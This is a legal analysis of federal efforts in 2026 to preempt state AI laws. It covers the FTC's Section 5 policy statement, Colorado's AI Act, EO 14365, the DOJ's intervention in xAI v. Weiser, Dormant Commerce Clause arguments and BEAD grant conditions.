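If a company promises one thing and secretly builds another, ordinary deception law applies, whatever the company's motive. The FTC's critics mostly accept this, but they complain that the proposal does not explain which hidden goals count as deceptive. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that users often expect this. It also admits in a footnote that "the exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

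The FTC's examples all point in one political direction. Sayyed notes that the FTC worries about companies that adjust outputs for "equity" or "historical injustices", but exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce content that the First Amendment does not protect. A user who meets an undisclosed safety refusal also does not get what they asked for. The FTC could defend the distinction with evidence that users expect the refusals and not the other adjustments, but it offers none.

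The proposal also treats an adjustment to prevent discrimination as a loss of accuracy, which is often false. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office gives the example of a genetic risk tool that worked less well for non-white patients because its training data came from a racially homogeneous group. Correcting such a bias makes the tool more accurate. In other cases the adjustment does reduce accuracy. For example, a lender that forces its model to approve two groups at equal rates may predict defaults less well. The FTC's theory fits those cases better, provided the developer has promised the most accurate prediction and hidden the adjustment.

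The proposal also raises a constitutional problem, which matters for preemption because only a valid federal law can displace a state law. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) compares the proposal to a federal agency telling newspapers either to drop an undisclosed ideological aim or to print a prominent disclaimer. The groups argue that this would violate the First Amendment because the Supreme Court said in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that government may not decide the right balance of private expression. The FTC would probably answer that it is policing misleading commercial claims, which the First Amendment does not protect. That answer works for a false advertisement about a product's accuracy, but less well if the FTC has to judge whether a chatbot's answer on a contested historical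 question is ideological before it can call the advertisement false.

### Whether Colorado's law requires deception

Even if the FTC is right about users and steering, it still has to show a conflict with a particular state law. Its proposal discusses both Colorado's original Act and the replacement, SB 26-189. According to Arnold & Porter, the FTC objects that the replacement may leave AI companies liable when their customers use a product in a discriminatory way. A developer worried about such claims might change its model's outputs without telling anyone.

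The statute gives this theory little support. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation point out that the statute covers only consequential decisions about people, so it does not govern a chatbot's answer to a factual question. The statute's liability provision allocates fault in lawsuits under existing discrimination law. A developer can be at fault only for uses it intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

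The supposed conflict therefore depends on choices that Colorado leaves to the company. It arises only if the developer decides to alter its outputs, the alteration makes them less accurate, and the developer conceals this from customers who expected otherwise. ICLE responds that speculation about how a company might react to a law does not make it impossible to comply with both that law and Section 5.

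Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act creates the same incentive. It restricts hiring tests that disproportionately exclude people of one race or sex without a business justification, which gives employers a reason to want software that avoids this. If an incentive to adjust outputs were enough to create a conflict, Section 5 would conflict with Title VII too. President Trump told agencies in 2025 to give such disparate-impact cases low priority, but the statute has not changed, and under *Garcia*, enforcement priorities do not preempt state law.

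The FTC's position on disclosure is an even bigger difficulty. Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces the agency's summary, which accepts that a company can avoid deception by making truthful representations "about the aims of its model". Sayyed concludes that a developer can adjust its system to satisfy Colorado, tell users that it has done so, and comply with both laws. The developer is in the same position as the avocado growers in *Florida Lime*. Unlike the generic drug makers in *PLIVA*, it does not need a federal agency's permission to change what it tells customers.

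Disclosure might be awkward in practice. The FTC wants it to be prominent and persistent, and thinks a line buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Arnold & Porter say it is unclear whether a company could just state that its outputs are designed to comply with the law, including anti-discrimination law. But even if disclosure is burdensome, it still allows a company to obey both federal and state law.

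The argument is even weaker against California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Their publication and reporting duties do not concern the accuracy of a model's answers, and they give the public more information about the developer.

### What weight a policy statement carries

A court would not have to accept the FTC's view, because policy statements, like other agency guidance, are not binding. In *Comcast v. FCC* (2010), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Communications Commission order requiring Comcast to change how it managed internet traffic. The order relied partly on principles from a 2005 policy statement, and the court held that such statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court likewise gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's assertion, in the preamble to a regulation, that federal law preempted state claims over drug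 labels.

An agency's reading can still persuade a court if it is well reasoned. But the FTC's reasoning on preemption is very short and cites only one case, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline* (1988). There the Court held that Michigan could not require interstate gas pipeline companies to get state approval before issuing securities, because the Natural Gas Act gave a federal agency comprehensive control over pipeline rates and facilities. Section 5 is a general ban on unfair and deceptive conduct and does not give the FTC similar control over AI. The FTC also cannot rely on its own AI consumer protection cases, because none appeared to have led to a decision on the merits when TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy group, reviewed them in March.

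### The best case for the FTC

The FTC is right that obeying state law does not excuse deception. In the 1980s, an FTC rule banned certain harsh debt-collection terms in consumer loans, including some that state laws expressly allowed, and creditors sued. IAPP's *A View from DC* says an appeals court upheld the rule because the FTC had written it to override state law only where the two directly conflicted. A company that advertises an unadjusted lending model and secretly adjusts it could therefore face an FTC case, even if it made the change to avoid liability in Colorado. Sayyed and ICLE both want the FTC to make this point and drop its broader suggestion of preemption.

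The FTC is also right that Section 5 would displace a state law that required deception. Suppose a state ordered developers of lending software to adjust credit scores and forbade them to disclose the adjustment to the lenders who bought the software. If the adjustment mattered to lenders and a developer's marketing implied that the scores were unadjusted, the developer could not obey the state without breaking federal law. None of the main comments on the proposal identifies a state law like this.

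For laws that don't require deception, the FTC would need to rely on obstacle preemption. Arnold & Porter outline a possible argument that laws like Colorado's pressure developers to alter outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes undisclosed distortion more likely. This argument is better than the one the FTC published because it doesn't depend on Colorado requiring deception or on disclosure being impossible.

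The argument that Section 5 of the FTC Act preempts Colorado's AI law would probably fail. In *Geier*, the federal regulation struck a deliberate balance that the state claim would have upset, whereas Section 5 strikes no balance between accuracy and fairness in AI. Colorado's notice and explanation duties also make adjustments harder to hide. To win, the FTC would need evidence that developers were distorting their products because of the law and could not explain this to customers. It would also need to persuade a court to find a conflict based on the general purpose of a 1914 statute.

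Opponents of Colorado's law may have a better claim under the First Amendment. The FTC suggests in a footnote that a state could not restrict truthful speech merely because it might lead someone else to discriminate. It treats this as a separate question from Section 5. A court that agreed with the FTC's suggestion could strike down the state law without finding a conflict with a federal statute.

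## What the President and federal agencies can do without a new statute

An executive order does not preempt state law by itself, so EO 14365 directs federal officials to use powers they already have. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives them six tasks. Two are an FTC policy statement, which the agency has proposed, and recommendations to Congress, which the White House has sent. The other four are a Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws, a possible disclosure standard from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), Justice Department lawsuits, and conditions on federal grants.

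### The Commerce Department's list

The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish an evaluation of state AI laws. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with the policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework, including at a minimum those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or may compel unconstitutional disclosures. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the department had missed the deadline. The department has probably not published the evaluation since. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) reported that a notice on broadband grants that was meant to rely on the evaluation was also still missing in late September.

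The list would not change any state's law, but two other parts of the order depend on it. The FCC has no deadline to open its proceeding until the list is published, and then it has 90 days. The broadband penalty applies only to states with a law on the list. The order lets the Justice Department challenge unlisted laws too, so the Department does not have to wait for the list.

It is unclear whether California's SB 53 would be on the list. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the research institute LawAI, notes that the final order does not criticise SB 53 by name, unlike a draft leaked in November 2025. Bullock still thought the administration would probably target SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

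### Agency rules and the FCC

An FCC standard, like any agency rule, could preempt state law only within the power Congress delegated. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had told states how to depreciate telephone companies' equipment when setting local phone rates. The Supreme Court sided with the states because the Communications Act of 1934 left local rates to them. The Court said an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone to override state legislation, until Congress confers that power.

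*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) applied this principle to deregulation. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, and had forbidden states to adopt their own. As part of the repeal, it classified broadband as an "information service", a category over which the Act gives it little authority. A federal appeals court upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules. The court held that where the FCC cannot regulate, "it equally lacks the power to preempt state law". A deliberately light federal rule can still preempt state law, as the airbag rule did in *Geier*, but the agency in that case had the authority to impose a stricter one.

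EO 14365 asks the FCC to consider a "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that preempts conflicting State laws". SB 53 and the RAISE Act are the obvious targets. The FCC would need authority over AI developers, which it has never claimed. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025), an analysis of the order's leaked draft, says that precedent puts AI systems outside both of the Communications Act's main categories, "telecommunications services" and "information services".

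Lawrence Spiwak reaches the same conclusion in a policy paper that Bullock quotes. He thinks it "highly unlikely the FCC will succeed" and calls the attempt to stretch the Act "a Quixotic exercise in futility". His view deserves particular weight because he staunchly supports preemption and would like the FCC to win. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge essentially agrees with him.

A chatbot that people use over the internet is arguably an information service, because the Act defines that term partly as a capability for "generating" information via telecommunications. Bullock may therefore put the point about information services too strongly. But this reading would help the FCC little, because *Mozilla* shows how weak the agency's power over information services is. The definition also describes a service that customers receive, whereas SB 53 mostly regulates how a developer manages and reports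 risk. Section 253 of the Act lets the FCC preempt state rules that prohibit telecommunications service, but a duty to publish an AI safety framework does not prohibit anyone from providing that service.

After *Loper Bright*, the FCC could not count on courts to defer to any of these readings. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit relied on that case to strike down the FCC's revived net neutrality rules, and net neutrality is much closer to the agency's traditional work than AI is.

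The major questions doctrine is a further obstacle. Under *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance must point to "clear congressional authorization". The doctrine would almost certainly apply if the FCC claimed that the Communications Act covers the development of AI models, and the FCC has no clear authorisation for that claim.

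The FCC could obey the order without facing these problems, since the order only requires it to determine "whether" to adopt a standard. Bullock suggests the result might be a proposal for Congress to enact. Such a proposal would displace no state law unless Congress passed it.

The Commerce Department has a somewhat better claim than the FCC to demand information from AI developers. Under President Biden, it tried to make frontier developers report to it under the Defense Production Act, which gives the executive branch some power to gather information from industry. Bullock calls the attempt controversial and knows of no similar authority for the FCC. Even a valid federal reporting duty of this kind would not obviously preempt SB 53, because a developer can report to both the federal government and California.

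### The AI Litigation Task Force

The Attorney General created the AI Litigation Task Force on 9 January 2026. The founding memorandum, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), gives it the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws that are inconsistent with the order's policy. The Attorney General or a designee chairs the task force, and its members come from the Civil Division, the Solicitor General's office and other parts of the department.

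The department can choose to challenge a state law because it is inconsistent with the President's policy, but a court cannot strike the law down for that reason. The memorandum therefore repeats the order's legal grounds: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is "otherwise unlawful".

Bullock predicted "slim pickings" on preemption. If existing federal rules plausibly preempted an expensive state AI law, the companies paying for it could already have sued. This inference is fair but not conclusive, because a company might rather comply with a law than be known for fighting it. The federal government has more lawyers and does not share that concern.

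### xAI v. Weiser

The first test came in Colorado. xAI sued the state's attorney general, Philip Weiser, on 9 April 2026 over SB 24-205, the original AI Act. As Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) sets out, the company argued that the Act:

- compelled and restricted speech in breach of the First Amendment;
- burdened interstate commerce;
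- was too vague to satisfy due process;
- violated equal protection by exempting efforts to increase diversity.

The United States joined the case on 24 April. Its complaint has two counts, both under the Equal Protection Clause. The first alleges that the Act forced companies to discriminate, because a developer or deployer liable for unintended disparities would adjust its system by race or sex to remove them. The second alleges that the diversity exemption allows intentional discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) said when announcing the suit that laws like Colorado's "force AI models to produce false results". That resembles the FTC's theory of preemption, but the complaint does not plead preemption.

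The choice may have been partly procedural. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *xAI v. Weiser* shows that the government relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives it an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the Attorney General certifies as important. The court allowed it to join the same day. The FTC also had not yet published its proposal. So the lack of a preemption claim is only modest evidence that the department's lawyers thought one would fail.

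If the equal protection claim succeeded, its effects would extend well beyond AI. A ruling that liability for unintended disparities forces companies to discriminate would also threaten Title VII's limits on hiring tests. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the Court would eventually have to decide whether such liability is consistent with equal protection, but it has not yet done so.

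Colorado did not defend its Act in court. xAI did not oppose a motion to pause the case, and a magistrate judge granted it on 27 April. The order bars the attorney general from starting any investigation or enforcement under SB 24-205 or a replacement enacted in the same legislative session. This ban covers conduct up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's planned request for a preliminary injunction, which xAI need not file until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules.

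This largely explains the conflicting reports about enforcement of the replacement, SB 26-189. The law can take effect on 1 January 2027, as the draft rules assume, but the attorney general cannot enforce it until the pause ends. The order by its terms protects every company, not just xAI.

The case was still open in mid-November. Colorado has repealed the duty at the centre of both complaints, so xAI and the government will probably have to amend their complaints or drop much of the case. The federal intervention has helped delay enforcement of a state AI law without a ruling that the law was invalid.

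### The Minnesota case

The government took a smaller part in xAI's next challenge. Minnesota's HF 1606 bars companies from letting users of their websites, apps or software "nudify" people. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Ellison files opposition to latest X.AI attempt* (2026) that xAI sued on 29 July, three days before the law took effect, and that the court refused to temporarily block it. On 18 August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, a brief that lets the government give its views without becoming a party.

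The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* reported that the department's brief took no position on whether to grant an injunction. The brief cited EO 14365 and argued that Minnesota's law is broader than federal law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the brief's example of an artificial image of "a shirtless man in a swimming pool", which the state law would cover and the federal definition would not.

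That difference may help xAI argue that the state law restricts too much speech, but it establishes preemption only if Congress meant the federal law to be a ceiling. The judge heard arguments on 19 August and said he would rule soon.

The Justice Department does not appear to have filed a suit of its own against a state AI law, and it has not joined a challenge to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In November it created another AI task force, but *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) describes its job as coordinating criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, not challenging state laws.

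### The Dormant Commerce Clause

The order's first suggested ground for lawsuits is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. This Dormant Commerce Clause theory is separate from preemption because it does not require a federal law that displaces the state law. It rests on the clause of the Constitution that gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts read that clause as limiting the states even when Congress has not acted, though Congress can lift the limit by authorising the state law.

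The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against state AI laws in September 2025. According to Bullock, it relied on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a state law that does not discriminate against other states is still invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had required a grower to pack its cantaloupes in the state so that buyers would know the fruit came from Arizona. To comply, the grower would have had to build a new packing plant. The firm argued that laws like the RAISE Act burden developers nationwide and are unlikely to make New Yorkers much safer.

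Bullock replies with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), in which the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers had been kept in tight confinement, even though nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states. Bullock reads the case mainly to mean that a state law is generally safe unless it purposefully favours in-state businesses, which SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not do. Bullock adds that whether a safety law is worth its cost is a policy judgment for New York's legislature, and that the Court in *Pike* distinguished safety laws from Arizona's packing rule.

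*Ross* is less helpful to the states than this suggests. Six justices wrote or joined opinions that kept *Pike* balancing for laws that do not discriminate. The passage Bullock quotes, about leaving policy choices to the people and their representatives, comes from a part of Justice Gorsuch's opinion that only two other justices joined. Five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. The producers lost because one of those five, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, did not think judges could weigh that burden against California's moral interest in how farmers treat pigs.

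*Ross* clearly weakened one of xAI's objections to Colorado's original Act, that it applied to a system that affected even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it. The Court rejected a general rule against state laws that have practical effects elsewhere. If California can set conditions for pork from Iowa farms, New York can probably set conditions for a model that a Californian company offers to New Yorkers. A rule on training a model that nobody used in New York would be much harder to defend.

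Older transport cases give Andreessen Horowitz better support than *Pike* does. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required curved mudguards on trucks while Arkansas required straight ones. The Court struck down the Illinois rule, even though it was a safety law, because truckers could not easily use the same equipment in both states. A developer that trains one model for the whole country has a similar interest in uniform rules.

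The main frontier laws do not contradict each other. For example, a developer that meets New York's shorter incident-reporting deadline also meets California's. Bullock points out that frontier developers already write and publish safety protocols of the kind SB 53 requires, so the extra burden looks small. A *Pike* challenge to either law would therefore probably fail. It would have a better chance if one state required a developer to adjust a model in a way that another state prohibited, and the developer could not cheaply make two versions.

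Colorado has also made its position easier to defend by replacing its original Act, which xAI said might require it to retrain its models nationwide. The new law mainly governs how deployers make decisions about people, and a company can comply in Colorado without changing its practices in Texas.

### Broadband money

EO 14365 also tries to influence states through federal grants. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that runs BEAD, was to declare states with listed AI laws ineligible for "non-deployment" funds, which are for uses other than building networks. Up to $21 billion is at stake. The grant condition does not preempt state law, so a state that loses the money can still enforce its AI law, and a company cannot use the condition as a defense in court.

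NTIA has not carried out the threat. Roll Call reports that the agency was due in March to issue its policy notice and guidance on how states could spend the money, but released neither. In September it said it would use some of the remaining money for another round of network building. A bipartisan group of senators then asked it to release the spending guidance.

California's experience shows how NTIA might use grant terms against state laws. In November the state accepted a $1.4 billion grant but told the Commerce Department that its terms did not override state law (Neenan, 2026, *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*). The dispute concerned California's rules on net neutrality and on telephone companies' duty to serve everyone, not its AI laws (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

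### The limits on grant conditions

Congress can attach conditions to grants under its spending power. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that withheld 5 per cent of certain highway funds from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court said a condition must serve the general welfare, be unambiguous, relate to the purpose of the federal programme and not require states to do anything unconstitutional. It must also leave the state a real choice.

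In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court found for the first time that a condition on federal funding left states no real choice. Chief Justice John Roberts called the Affordable Care Act's threat to states "a gun to the head". States that did not expand Medicaid could lose all their federal money for the programme, which was more than 10 per cent of an average state's budget.

The BEAD condition has a more basic problem, because Congress did not enact it. The 2021 statute set a formula for dividing the money among the states and did not mention AI laws. This supports claims that NTIA would be exceeding its authority and, under *Dole*, that states had no clear notice of the condition when they joined the programme. The statute lets NTIA approve "any use determined necessary" to further the programme's goals, but that power to approve how a state spends its grant does not obviously extend to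 judging the state's unrelated laws.

The order's stated link between state AI laws and BEAD is that fragmented AI laws threaten BEAD-funded networks and the AI applications that rely on them. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, because a transparency duty on AI companies has little effect on whether an internet provider can lay cable. The administration could reply that demand for AI helps pay for networks, but NTIA could then use the same reasoning to object to almost any state law on online business.

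Bullock also thinks the condition is arguably coercive, but this is probably the states' weakest argument. Split equally among the 56 states and territories, $21 billion is less than $400 million each, paid once. Losing it would hurt, but far less than losing all Medicaid money.

In November 2025, a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against similar conditions imposed by the Transportation Department, which had required grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. Bullock reports that the court found the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), and violated the Spending Clause.

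States would find it harder to challenge NTIA. The BEAD statute exempts the agency's decisions from the APA, and in suits under the statute, courts can overturn them essentially only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States claiming that NTIA exceeded its powers would have to argue that their claim does not arise "under" the statute. Bullock says that courts sometimes accept this argument, but only as a narrow exception. The constitutional claim is more likely to be heard, because the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must speak clearly to bar such claims.

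The order also directs every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants, but sets no deadline for doing so. A state with a disfavoured AI law might have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while it receives the money. Bullock estimates that discretionary grants make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion that the federal government gives state and local governments each year. The legal position varies by grant, because some statutes give agencies wide discretion over who receives the money and others give very little.

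### Effects on state legislatures

A threat to withhold money can change state policy even if a court would eventually reject the threat, since a ruling might take years. Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, whom Bullock quotes, observed in 2025 that small conservative states with large rural populations need BEAD money, while California and New York can do without it. The pressure is therefore strongest on states that did not pass the laws the administration most dislikes.

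Some evidence points to a wider effect. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counted 29 states that had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggests that federal preemption efforts may have contributed. But Texas and three other states hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten-state drop. The total number of new AI laws also did not fall dramatically, so these efforts may have discouraged some legislatures without slowing the most active ones.
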